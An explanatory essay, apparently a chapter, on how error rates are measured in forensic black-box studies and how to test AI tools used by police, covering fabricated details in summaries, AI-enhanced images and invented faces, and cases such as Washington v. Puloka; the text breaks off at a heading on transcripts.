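Fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study seldom answered "inconclusive" on different-source pairs, so how the researchers counted those answers made little difference. In firearms studies, the counting method can change the result greatly. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), an FBI-led study, 173 American examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases. The researchers deliberately made the comparisons hard by using guns from the same production runs and steel ammunition that takes marks poorly. When the bullets came from different guns, examiners gave 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive answers.

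Twenty errors in 2,842 answers is an error rate of 0.7 percent. If only definite answers count, the rate is 20 in 981, or 2.0 percent. If inconclusive answers also count as errors, because the bullets came from different guns, the rate is 66 percent.

| Study | False positives as a share of definite answers | Share when inconclusives join the total |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints, 2011 | 0.17% | 0.15% |
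| Miami-Dade fingerprints, 2014 | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hicklin and colleagues, fingerprints | about 0.3% | about 0.2% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 1.9% | 0.9% |

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be false, because it makes no claim about where the bullet came from. Some bullets carry too few marks for an examiner to decide, and saying so is better than guessing. *Blind testing in firearms*, an account of a laboratory's blind quality-control programme, compares such answers to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the instrument cannot show whether a drug is present. But it advises laboratories to examine any inconclusive answer on a test they meant to be decidable, since it may point to a mistake.

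PCAST objected to including inconclusive answers in the denominator of the error rate. Suppose examiners take 1,000 tests and give 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false identifications. The error rate over all tests is 1 percent, even though every definite answer is wrong. Since prosecutors mostly use definite answers, PCAST wanted juries to hear the error rate among those.

*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) traces the current practice to about 1998, when the main American proficiency-testing firm stopped marking inconclusive answers as errors. According to trial testimony the paper cites, the firm made the change partly because of high error rates in firearms work.

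Inconclusive answers can also hide a difference in difficulty from someone who reads only the error rates. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners had nearly the same error rates on cartridge cases from two pistol models, a Beretta and a HiPoint. But their rate of correctly matching same-source pairs was 11.9 percentage points lower for the Beretta, and more frequent inconclusive answers accounted for almost all of that difference.

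The 66 percent figure measures how often examiners failed to clear a gun that had not fired the bullet. Monson and colleagues are right that this is not the risk of a false accusation, but it matters a great deal to the gun's owner. Seven percent of the examiners worked under laboratory policies against clearing a gun on the fine marks alone. Studies should publish the count of every kind of answer. A court can then use the rate among definite answers when an examiner has declared a match, and use the other counts to judge how often the method helps.

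### Missing answers

Inconclusive answers appear in the data, but many comparisons are never answered at all. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that examiners left about 35 percent of their assigned bullet comparisons undone across all stages of the FBI firearms study. In a study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on at least one different-source pair, and those 185 completed 63 percent of their assigned pairs.

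Gaps like these make the published error rate too low if examiners skip the problems they would have got wrong, whereas random gaps would do little harm. If examiners leave out 35 percent of a test, and their error rate on that part would have been five times their rate on the rest, the true rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.4 times the published one.

Nobody knows whether the real multiplier is close to that. Khan and Carriquiry looked for clues in the palm-print data. Examiners employed outside the United States had made half the false identifications, though they were only 18 percent of the active participants. They also made up 29 percent of the people who left more than half the test blank, against an expected 19 percent. A gap that large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, which Khan and Carriquiry call weak evidence. They found a similar pattern for examiners at unaccredited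 laboratories, but none for two other traits linked to error. Participants may have been too busy to finish, as researchers usually say, but busy people may also do the easy comparisons first.

All the studies they reviewed also relied on volunteers. Accounts differ on who could join the FBI firearms study. Khan and Carriquiry report that it accepted only members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public crime laboratories. Monson and colleagues write that membership was not required, and that they sought volunteers from every employment situation except self-employment. Of 60 firearms experts whose CVs appeared in a legal database, 38 percent were both members of the association and publicly employed, so the rules that Khan and Carriquiry describe would have excluded most of them. A confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in a sample, so it does not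 correct for testing unrepresentative examiners or using easy problems.

Hicklin and colleagues addressed part of the problem by not letting participants skip or reorder the pairs. An examiner could still stop early, but could not pick out the easy pairs. Testing a language model is easier in this respect because it does not rely on volunteers who may lose interest. Testers can still lose answers through crashes, time-outs and blocked requests, or choose convenient inputs.

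### A black-box study for generated text

The Department of Justice disputes PCAST's view that only black-box studies can establish error rates for methods like fingerprint comparison. Whoever is right, a police department that wants to know how often a summary tool invents details has little choice but to run the tool and count the invented details. The steps below use recorded interviews as the example, but they would also work for medical notes or financial documents.

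Testers first need inputs with known content. They can write scripts and have actors perform them, which gives full control over the words, or they can take real recordings and have two people transcribe each one independently. Scripted interviews tend to be too clean, and careful listeners disagree about parts of real ones, so a good test probably uses both. The recordings should also be new to the model.

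The test inputs also have to be as hard as real cases. Testers can get a rate that applies to the department's work by using a random sample of its own recordings, with enough noisy, crowded and interpreter-assisted ones to report on separately. They can also add the textual version of a close lookalike, which is an interview that lacks a detail such interviews usually contain. For example, the witness describes a getaway car without its colour, or a burglary with no sign of a forced door. These traps show what the tool does where it is most likely to invent a detail. Testers should report the trap results separately, because traps are much rarer in ordinary work than in the test.

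Next, a tester splits each output into separate claims. "A man in a red jacket hit the clerk and ran north" contains at least three claims: a man hit the clerk, he wore a red jacket, and he ran north. If nobody mentioned a jacket, one claim in three is false, but a tester who treated the whole sentence as one claim would report an error rate of 100%. Finer splitting usually produces a lower error rate from the same text. Testers therefore have to fix the splitting rules before the test and use the same rules for every tool. It also helps to report errors per page.

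Scorers compare each claim with the recording and give it one of three marks:

- *Supported*: the recording contains it.
- *Distorted*: the recording contains something corresponding, but the output has changed it, for example by giving a remark to the wrong speaker, dropping a "not" or turning "maybe" into a fact.
- *Fabricated*: nothing in the recording corresponds to it.

Scored this way, the forty-claim page described earlier has 37 supported claims, two distorted claims (the slightly wrong street name and the misattributed remark) and one fabricated claim (the unmentioned weapon). A claim counts as fabricated even if it later turns out to be true, because the tool had no basis for it. People will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is distorted or fabricated, so two people should score each claim independently, and the testers should publish how often the two scorers disagreed.

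To measure omissions, a person listens to the recording before anyone reads the tool's output and makes a separate list of every fact that a proper summary should include. Scorers then count how many of those facts are missing from the summary. Without this step, a tool could get a perfect score with a summary that said only "The witness was interviewed." The list is made first because someone who has just read a fluent summary tends to think it covers what was important.

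Scorers should not know which tool wrote a text, or whether a person wrote it. Including reports written by officers also provides a comparison. People leave things out and misremember, so a tool with a 1 percent fabrication rate may or may not be worse than the officer it replaces. The testers should also plant some false claims. If scorers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about a tenth of the real ones, provided the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

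### Counting refusals

A chatbot that answers "I can't tell from this recording" is like a firearms examiner who reports an inconclusive result. The examiner's result leaves the question open, because two bullets either came from the same gun or did not, even when nobody can tell which. But if the question is about a car's colour and the witness never mentioned it, "the witness didn't mention the colour" is the complete and correct answer.

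Testers can include questions that the source does not answer. They score a refusal as correct on those questions and as a missed answer on questions the source does answer. This reduces disputes over inconclusive answers, because testers know from the source which refusals were justified. It works less well when the source is a recording that is hard to hear, because testers then have to decide in advance what a careful listener could make out.

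Suppose a tool gets 1,000 questions that the source does answer. It answers 600 correctly, invents an answer to 30 and refuses 370. The fabrication rate is 3 percent of all questions and 4.8 percent of the questions it answered. A user who has received an answer needs the second figure. The 37 percent refusal rate shows how often the tool fails to help when the source has the answer, and how much a developer could have lowered the first figure by making the tool refuse more.

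The published counts should also include crashes and empty replies. If the testers reran the tool until it produced something, they measured the tool with retries and should report that.

### Measuring the grader

Scoring 300 reports by hand, with 40 claims per report and a minute per claim, would take one person 200 hours. Many testers would like to use another AI model as the grader instead. That can work, but the grader is also untested until someone measures its errors against careful human scoring.

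Let *p* be the true share of fabricated claims, *s* the share of fabricated claims that the grader flags, and *f* the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If 100 of 10,000 claims are fabricated, a grader that detects 80 percent of fabricated claims (*s*) and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound ones (*f*) will flag 80 fabricated claims and 198 sound ones. The measured fabrication rate will be 2.8 percent, although the true rate is 1 percent, and most of the flags will be false alarms. If the same grader raised no false alarms, the measured rate would be 0.8 percent, which would make the tool look better than it is.

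The correction works only if *s* and *f* are known accurately, and when errors are rare, *f* must be known very accurately. A grader that raised no false alarms on 300 sound claims could still have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, as large as the rate the testers are trying to measure. It is safer to use the grader as a filter. People check all 278 flagged claims, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many fabrications the grader missed.

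A grader may also miss the same errors as the model it grades. The Justice Department once suggested to PCAST that multiplying two examiners' error rates shows how often both will be wrong about the same print. PCAST answered that this assumes their errors are unrelated, whereas a hard print may mislead both. Two language models trained on similar text may likewise both overlook an invented detail as ordinary as a silver Honda. To measure *s* fairly, testers should therefore plant fabrications that sound natural, preferably ones a model wrote.

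### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the testers find no fabrications at all. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

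*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 3 percent. Three hundred lower the bound to about 1 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The approximation is rough for ten clean trials, where the exact bound is 26 percent, so a department that tries a new tool on ten recordings and finds nothing wrong has not ruled out errors in a quarter of its reports.

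About seven months after their first study, the FBI researchers retested 75 of the examiners, who gave 476 definite answers on different-source pairs with no false identifications. They correctly judged four pairs that the same examiners had gotten wrong the first time. The upper bound on the false identification rate was still 3/476, or about 1 in 160, so the perfect score did not show that anyone had improved.

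The 3 rises to about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 11.8 for six. Dividing 3,628 by 11.8 gives PCAST's figure of roughly 1 in 306 for the first FBI study.

The estimate depends on the trials being independent. Running the same recording through a tool 300 times shows how consistently the tool handles that recording, but reveals very little about how it will handle others. For a claim about recordings in general, *n* is the number of different recordings.

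### Forty claims on a page

An error rate per claim can sound reassuring when the rate per document is not. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that a document with *k* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1 percent and *k* = 40, this is 33 percent, so a tool that gets 99 percent of its claims right would put at least one error on about one page in three. To reduce that to one page in a hundred, the error rate per claim would have to be about 1 in 4,000.

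But claims on the same page are not independent. If the software mistakes one speaker for another, it may misattribute every remark the speaker made. A noisy recording raises the risk of error in every claim based on it. A language model also builds each sentence on the ones before, so an invented knife in the second paragraph may lead to an invented stab wound in the fourth.

With the same 1 percent error rate per claim, the true share of pages containing an error could be much lower than 33 percent or slightly higher, depending on how the errors are distributed. If every claim on one page in a hundred is wrong and the other pages are perfect, only 1 percent of pages contain an error. If no page has more than one error, 40 percent of pages contain one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting the documents that have at least one error instead of calculating their share from the rate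 per claim.

Clustering also makes a test weaker than it looks. Statisticians describe it with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if errors on the same page are unrelated and 1 if a page is always entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* claims on each page, the effective number of independent claims is roughly the total divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

A test of 100 pages with 40 claims each has 4,000 claims. If testers find no errors and the claims are independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.075 percent. With *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 4.9, so the test is equivalent to only about 816 independent claims and the bound rises to 0.37 percent. A test with no errors can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so testers have to take a value from an earlier test or assume a cautious one. They can avoid needing *ρ* by treating each page as a single trial, which gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the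 share of pages with any error. This bound is higher, but it is more relevant to a reader of one report, who cares whether that report contains an error.

The FBI firearms study had the same problem with examiners instead of pages. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and one of them wrongly identified 4 of 18 different-source pairs. Monson and colleagues therefore rejected the usual formula, which assumes that everyone has the same error rate, and used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a separate rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. The upper limit of their 95 percent interval for the average rate was 1.42 percent, compared with about 1.1 percent under the usual formula. Testers can fit the same model to documents. When a test contains enough errors, they can also resample whole documents at random thousands of times, recalculating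 the rate each time to see how much it varies.

### What testers have measured so far

Few published studies measure how often AI systems invent detail in investigative work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI tools for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information). More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one of the 74 measured how often a complete system for this work hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4 percent for a system that looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Palmieri and colleagues describe the test conditions as favourable and impossible to reproduce. They selected the studies by expert judgment, so they may have missed other measurements.

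The choice of test can greatly affect the results. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91 percent, against an average of 72 percent for 30 human experts. Other researchers tested language models on tasks closer to an analyst's real job: sorting through reports, searching for context and writing up the findings. On the harder tasks, none of the models reached a standard that analysts would accept. A model can't invent details on a multiple-choice test, because it only chooses among answers someone else has written.

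In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had GPT-4 extract evidence from the contents of a Samsung phone. The data came from a public competition for forensic examiners and had known solutions. GPT-4 processed 2,000 database rows and extracted 42 items, such as email addresses, timestamps and search queries. Forty were correct, which Khatiwala and colleagues report as 95 percent accuracy.

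Two errors in 42 items give an upper bound of about 14 percent on the error rate, even if the items are independent, and items from a single phone probably are not. The competition dates from 2021 and 2022, so published solutions may also have been in GPT-4's training data. Khatiwala and colleagues report that the system found 100 percent of the relevant evidence, but they assumed that it had missed nothing, and nobody appears to have listed in advance the relevant evidence in those rows.

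The two false items had passed a filter meant to stop them. GPT-4 gave each item a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the software discarded anything below 5, but the researchers found the errors only when they compared the results with the known solutions. In one worked example, the raw record contains an email address beginning "heisenbergercarro", but the extracted version begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence score of 10. This may be a typo in the paper, since a table elsewhere includes the missing letters. In a real case, an address missing two letters could belong to someone else.

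This is a reasonable pilot study, and it traces every item back to the row it came from, which makes errors much easier to find. The results do not support its conclusion that the method is legally sound. GPT-4 was also an old model by 2026, and a newer one might do better or fail in different places.

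## Enhanced and generated images

In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph on Facebook of an officer and three music-shop workers holding a bass guitar that police had recovered more than three years after its theft. The post called it a Fender worth $4,299, but the guitar in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter valued it at $600. The shop's manager told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the bass was a Fender. Police had told the manager that they used AI to improve the photograph because the bass looked "too blurry" in the original. *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written News Wire article based on RNZ's reporting, quotes a police statement that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus of the photo". Police said this went against their processes, and deleted the post.

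Viewers caught the error because they knew guitars and the caption contradicted the picture. The police also had a serial number that matched the stolen instrument. An investigator who sharpens a stranger's blurred face usually has nothing like that to check the result against.

### Why sharpening adds detail

Enlarging a photograph from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128 raises the pixel count from 256 to 16,384, or 64 output pixels for each input pixel. Suppose the small photograph is greyscale, and the camera made each of its pixels by averaging an 8-by-8 block of a sharper image. The average puts only one constraint on the block's 64 brightness values, so many different blocks could have produced it. A block with an average brightness of 100 could be plain skin, or slightly lighter skin with a small mole.

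With 256 possible shades per pixel, there are 256^16,384 possible large pictures but only 256^256 small ones, so on average 256^16,128 large pictures, or about 10^38,800, shrink to the same small one. Nearly all of them look like static, but the ones that look like faces include many different people.

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built a program that finds faces that match a blurred picture when shrunk. It starts with a random face from a generative model, shrinks it, compares it with the blurred picture and adjusts the face until the two match. Different starting faces lead to images of visibly different people that all shrink to the same blurred picture.

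Earlier programs avoided this choice. Their developers trained them to minimise the squared error of each pixel, and the best answer by that measure is the average of all the candidates, which is itself blurry. Suppose a pixel's true value has variance *σ*² across the candidates. The average then has an expected squared error of *σ*². A sharp candidate drawn at random has an expected squared error of

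*σ*² + *σ*² = 2*σ*²,

because the true value and the guess both vary around the average. The sharper picture looks better but is, on this measure, twice as wrong. Cohen (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a related result in information theory: a restoration that looks perfectly realistic carries at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

A model's training determines which candidates are likely. The face generator in PULSE was trained on photographs from Flickr, and Menon and colleagues cite a study in which about 73 percent of the faces it generated were of white people. They concluded that the bias carries over to any program built on that generator. Nobody outside the police knows which tool added the Squier logo, but a model trained on many images of bass guitars would have learned that a logo belongs on the headstock.

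Google researchers carried out the 16-to-128 enlargement with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021) showed 50 people a blurred face between the real photograph and the model's output, and asked which was the better high-quality version of the blurred picture. People chose the model's face about half the time, so they could not tell the generated face from the real one even with the blurred picture in view. The model also tended to drop moles, pimples and piercings, which are useful for telling people apart. Saharia and colleagues advised against any real-world use until researchers understood the model's biases.

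Shrinking the output and comparing it with the input would not have shown that these faces were wrong, because they matched almost perfectly, as any candidate would. Running the model again would not have helped either, because it produced nearly the same face each time. Newer models generate better faces, but they still receive only 256 pixels of input.

### What conventional adjustment does differently

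Raising the brightness of a photograph adds the same amount to every pixel. Raising it too far can also mislead, because it turns pale greys white and erases detail. But the result depends only on the original picture and the setting, so another analyst can repeat the step and check its effect.

Conventional enlargement, like generative enlargement, adds pixels that the camera did not record, a similarity that lawyers sometimes understate. The nearest-neighbour method copies each pixel into a block, and the bicubic method computes new pixels as weighted averages of those around them. Either method can turn one pixel into 64. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch points out that conventional methods apply published formulas to the recorded pixels, while a generative model also uses patterns from other people's pictures.

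More evidence can narrow the range of candidates. Surveillance video often shows a face in many frames, each blurred a little differently, and together they can hold more information than one frame. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines several low-resolution images of the same person. The model still fills in gaps, but there should be fewer of them.

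### Washington v. Puloka

In 2024, a Washington state court made what appears to be the first American ruling on AI-enhanced video at trial. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a sports bar. A bystander's iPhone video, already in evidence, showed about ten seconds of the shooting in low resolution with a lot of motion blur. The defence argued that Puloka had tried to calm the situation and fired in self-defence, and it wanted the jury to see a clearer, AI-enhanced version as well.

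Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer with no forensic training, made that version with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program popular with film studios, and then processed it in Adobe Premiere Pro. Racherbaeumer testified that Topaz added sharpness and smoother edges, but did not know what videos the developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. Topaz Labs told NBC News that it "strongly" recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

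The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side over the previous decade. Fredericks said that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. News coverage featured that number heavily, but a bicubic enlargement of four times in each direction would have added just as many pixels. His more damaging testimony, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, was that objects in the enhanced video had not kept their original shapes and colours. Topaz had also removed traces of compression, which can help an analyst tell which frames a phone stored whole and which it predicted from neighbouring frames to save space. An analyst needs to know this before relying on the position of a hand in one frame.

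FBI analysts also examined the video and found an "illusion of clarity", but the defence called the alleged changes "exaggerated and overblown" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

The judge excluded the enhanced version on three grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. First, the enhancement failed the *Frye* test, which requires a novel technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The judge took that community to be forensic video analysts, not video producers, and found that they had not peer-reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. Second, the judge found that the video failed the state's rule that expert evidence must be reliable and helpful. Third, the judge found that the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion and a "trial within a trial" about the software substantially outweighed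 the video's value as evidence. The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole.

Excluding the video probably did the defence little harm, because its other expert could work from the original. The ruling seems right, but the *Frye* test did not require anyone to measure how often Topaz gets details wrong, and the defence offered no validation tests. General acceptance is a poor substitute for that measurement. Forensic dentists, for example, generally accepted bite mark comparison without good evidence that it was accurate.

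### ChatGPT portraits from pencil sketches

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, generate suspect portraits from a witness's memory rather than a blurred photograph. Officer Mike Bonasera, the department's sketch artist, interviews the witness, draws the suspect by hand, and has ChatGPT turn the drawing into a photorealistic portrait. In Clark's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*, Bonasera gives examples of changes a witness might request, such as making the man older or the chin a little wider. The revisions continue until the witness says "that's the guy". The work used to take hours and now takes minutes.

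A photorealistic portrait needs details that a pencil drawing can leave vague, such as skin texture or the exact shape of an ear, so ChatGPT has to supply whatever the witness and the artist did not. Witnesses can correct features they remember but have no basis for objecting to ones they never noticed, so when they approve the whole face, nobody can tell which parts came from memory. Seeing a realistic face may also change what witnesses remember, which would matter if detectives later asked them to pick someone out of a lineup.

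The department used the method twice in 2025. In April it released a portrait of a man who had grabbed a young student, who escaped. In November it used the method for a suspect who had fired a gunshot in a residential area. Both images carried a notice that they were AI-generated and did not show a real person.

Before using the method on open cases, Bonasera tried it on sketches of suspects whom police had since arrested. The results impressed the police chief and the county attorney, according to Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*. This was a sensible first step, but a weak test. Sketches from cases that ended in an arrest may be better than average. The people judging the likeness knew whom the portrait was supposed to show, which tends to make people notice the features that match. There were apparently no lookalikes for comparison, and the department published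 no count of good and bad likenesses. A more informative test would have been to show strangers each portrait along with photographs of the suspect and several similar people, and see whether they chose the suspect more often than with the pencil sketch.

Bonasera's main reason for using AI is that people ignore pencil drawings. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* reports that the April portrait brought a "deluge of tips", citing his interview with The Washington Post. More tips help only if they are more likely to include the culprit. If a portrait triples the number of tips because more people think of a neighbour who resembles it, detectives have three times the work and visit more innocent people. Neither case had led to an arrest by late 2025, and Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts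 have doubts* found no other American department doing the same.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told the paper that a good thing about a sketch is that "it's sketchy," because its roughness shows how little anyone knows. Bonasera also acknowledged that a realistic portrait could suggest too much certainty. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union was less worried about portraits that are far off, which people would notice, than about several subtle differences that add up. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, said jurors know how drawing works and can discount a sketch, but nobody in court could explain how ChatGPT produced the portrait.

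The paper also noted that the April suspect looked strikingly like Bonasera. A day earlier, the department had posted AI-generated action figures of its officers, and the one of Bonasera had much the same face and moustache as the suspect. This could happen if ChatGPT tends to fill gaps with a stock face, although two pictures are not enough to show that it does.

### Wrong names from invented faces

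In January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minneapolis. People online used xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent, then ran a reverse image search on the invented face. The search led them to Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes this misidentification and an error in the opposite direction. After police arrested a suspect in the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, people online doubted that he was the right man because his mugshot did not match a widely shared surveillance photograph. Someone had "enhanced" that photograph with AI, and its facial features were almost entirely invented.

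In a similar case, users compared an AI-sharpened still from a deposition video of Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with other photographs of her. They decided that the still showed somebody else, according to the International Documentary Association. Invented detail can therefore lead people to identify an innocent person or rule out the right one.

After the Minneapolis case, Cooper and Farid measured how well chatbots can reconstruct masked faces. They removed the lower half of 400 faces, had ChatGPT and Gemini fill in the missing part, and compared the results with the originals using facial recognition software. They tested Grok on only 80 faces. On the software's similarity scale, two photographs of the same person average 0.71, and photographs of two different people average 0.04. The reconstructed faces scored between these values, averaging 0.34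 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini.

The second test used photographs of 91 US senators in pandemic masks. With the software set to accept one false match in 100, between 6 and 8 percent of the unmasked faces failed to match the senator's official portrait. At one in a million, between 45 and 52 percent failed, while genuine pairs of photographs almost never did. The stricter setting is the relevant one for searching the whole web, because a search of a million faces at one false match in 100 would return about 10,000 strangers.

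Roughly half the senators still matched at the strict setting. The visible eyes and forehead may explain much of this, and the chatbots may have seen the senators in training. Cooper and Farid did not report how well the masked photographs matched before the chatbots changed them, so it is unclear from the study whether unmasking helped or hurt. They also set the false match rates using ordinary photographs of different people. Nobody has shown that an invented face matches strangers at the same rate, and a match to a stranger was the error that led to Grove.

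### Does enhancement help anyone identify a face?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether enhancement helps face recognition, partly because they ran very different tests. Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) worked with Dubai Police and found a large benefit in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*. They took two photographs each of 3,000 people and degraded one photograph from each pair in seven ways. They then restored it with a diffusion model and checked whether recognition software matched it to the other photograph. Restoration raised accuracy from 29.1 to 84.5 percent overall, and from 4.8 to 90.5 percent for blurred images.

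This is possible, even though restoration can't recover information that the blur destroyed. A moderately blurred face may still contain enough information to distinguish people, but in a form that software trained on sharp photographs handles badly. Still, there are reasons to doubt the result. The 84.5 percent includes undamaged photographs, which scored 100 percent before and after restoration. The results for each type of damage are multiples of 1/21, which is odd for a test of 3,000 people and would make more sense if each came from 21 cases. The photographs come from a public collection of mostly famous people, whose faces the model may have learned. The paper also gives no false match rate, so it is unclear how often a restored face would match the wrong person.

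In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, Norman and Farid (2025) used a harder test. They gave recognition software a photograph and a lineup of six others, one of the same person and five of the closest lookalikes in a collection of 10,575 people. The software succeeded if it ranked the right person first. They then restored the lineup photographs with two tools that turn a face towards the camera (NextFace and CFR-GAN) and one that sharpens it (CodeFormer).

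| Treatment of the lineup photographs | Correct, ArcFace software | Correct, FaceNet software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer, all lineups | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer, selected lineups | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Restoring all the lineups made both programs, FaceNet and ArcFace, perform worse. Restoring only the lineups where the software would otherwise fail made them perform better, but in a real case nobody knows which lineups those are. Norman and Farid used the known answers to choose them for FaceNet. For ArcFace, they trained a second program to predict failures, and 91.6 percent of the failures it predicted were actual failures.

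Even the 92.8 percent may be too high, because only a predictor that made no mistakes would reach it. ArcFace got 10.5 percent of the lineups wrong, and restoration fixed 31.9 percent of those, so a perfect predictor would raise accuracy to 89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5, or about 92.8 percent. The test also differs from police work because the right person was always in the lineup and the tools altered the lineup photographs instead of the query. Police would normally enhance the blurred query and search a collection of clear mugshots.

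Smaller pieces of evidence are also mixed. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) shows examples in which enhancement corrected a wrong match from a surveillance camera, but selected examples do not show how often this happens. NIST's guidance document *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) shows a case in which a search with an original CCTV image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score, but a search with the enhanced image did not return it. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a restoration tool, warns that no method preserves identity perfectly and that a restored face may mislead anyone who uses it to recognise a person.

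The NIST document tells examiners to compare any candidate with the original image, never with the enhanced one. This is a good rule, but the search software has already picked people who resemble the invented face, and a very blurred original will fit many of them.

### A test that would settle it

To validate an enhancement tool, testers could photograph several hundred volunteers with ordinary surveillance cameras, at various distances and in poor light, and take clear portraits of them on another day. Digitally blurring good photographs is cheaper and gives exact control, but it leaves out the compression, smearing and overexposure that real cameras produce. The volunteers should not be famous, since a model trained on photographs of them can fill in details that are missing from the surveillance image.

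The test would use three versions of each poor-quality image: untouched, enlarged by a conventional method, and restored by the generative tool. Testers would fix the tool's version and settings in advance and restore each image several times. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the similarity scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

The testers would then search a large collection of portraits with each version and give the leading candidates to examiners, who decide whether any of them is the person in the image. No examiner should see the same person in more than one version. In half the searches, the person's portrait should be missing from the collection. Each version needs its own search because an invented face may have different lookalikes from the real one. The Minneapolis search, for example, found someone who resembled Grok's picture.

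Suppose there are 1,000 searches with the right person present and 1,000 without, and the results (invented here) are as follows.

| | Untouched image | Restored image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, person present | 300 | 420 |
| False identifications, person absent | 20 | 90 |

If the culprit is in the collection in only one casework search in ten, 1,000 searches would give 30 correct identifications and 18 false ones with the untouched images, and 42 correct and 81 false with the restored images. A developer could truthfully advertise 40 percent more correct identifications, even though the share of identifications that are wrong would rise from 38 to 66 percent, before counting wrong choices when the right person is present. Examiners should also rate their confidence, so that testers can compare the versions at the same false identification rate. Otherwise a tool that only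 makes examiners readier to declare a match could be mistaken for one that helps them tell people apart. Testers should also report an upper confidence bound for each rate.

Number plates and logos are easier to score, because each character is right, wrong or left unread. The test should include some plates that are too blurred for anyone to read, and a tool that returns a legible number for those has failed.

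Testing the Goodyear method requires a different experiment. Volunteers could watch a stranger briefly and work with a sketch artist a day or two later. Testers would then show the pencil sketch to some of the stranger's acquaintances and the ChatGPT portrait to others, and show both to people who know only a lookalike. They would count how often each picture leads to the right name and how often to a wrong one. To measure how the portrait affects memory, they would show it to half the volunteers, leave the other half with only the sketch, and then ask all of them to try to pick the stranger out of a lineup. Some lineups should not include the stranger.

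## Reports and summaries written by AI

Anyone who doubts an AI-drafted police report can usually check it against a recording, which is seldom possible with a sharpened image of a face. The best-documented product for drafting these reports is Draft One, announced in spring 2024 by Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras. It uses a language model to write the narrative part of an incident report from the audio of an officer's camera, without processing the video. Errors can enter at several points between the recording and the report's use in court, and they get harder to notice along the way.

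### From the audio to a transcript

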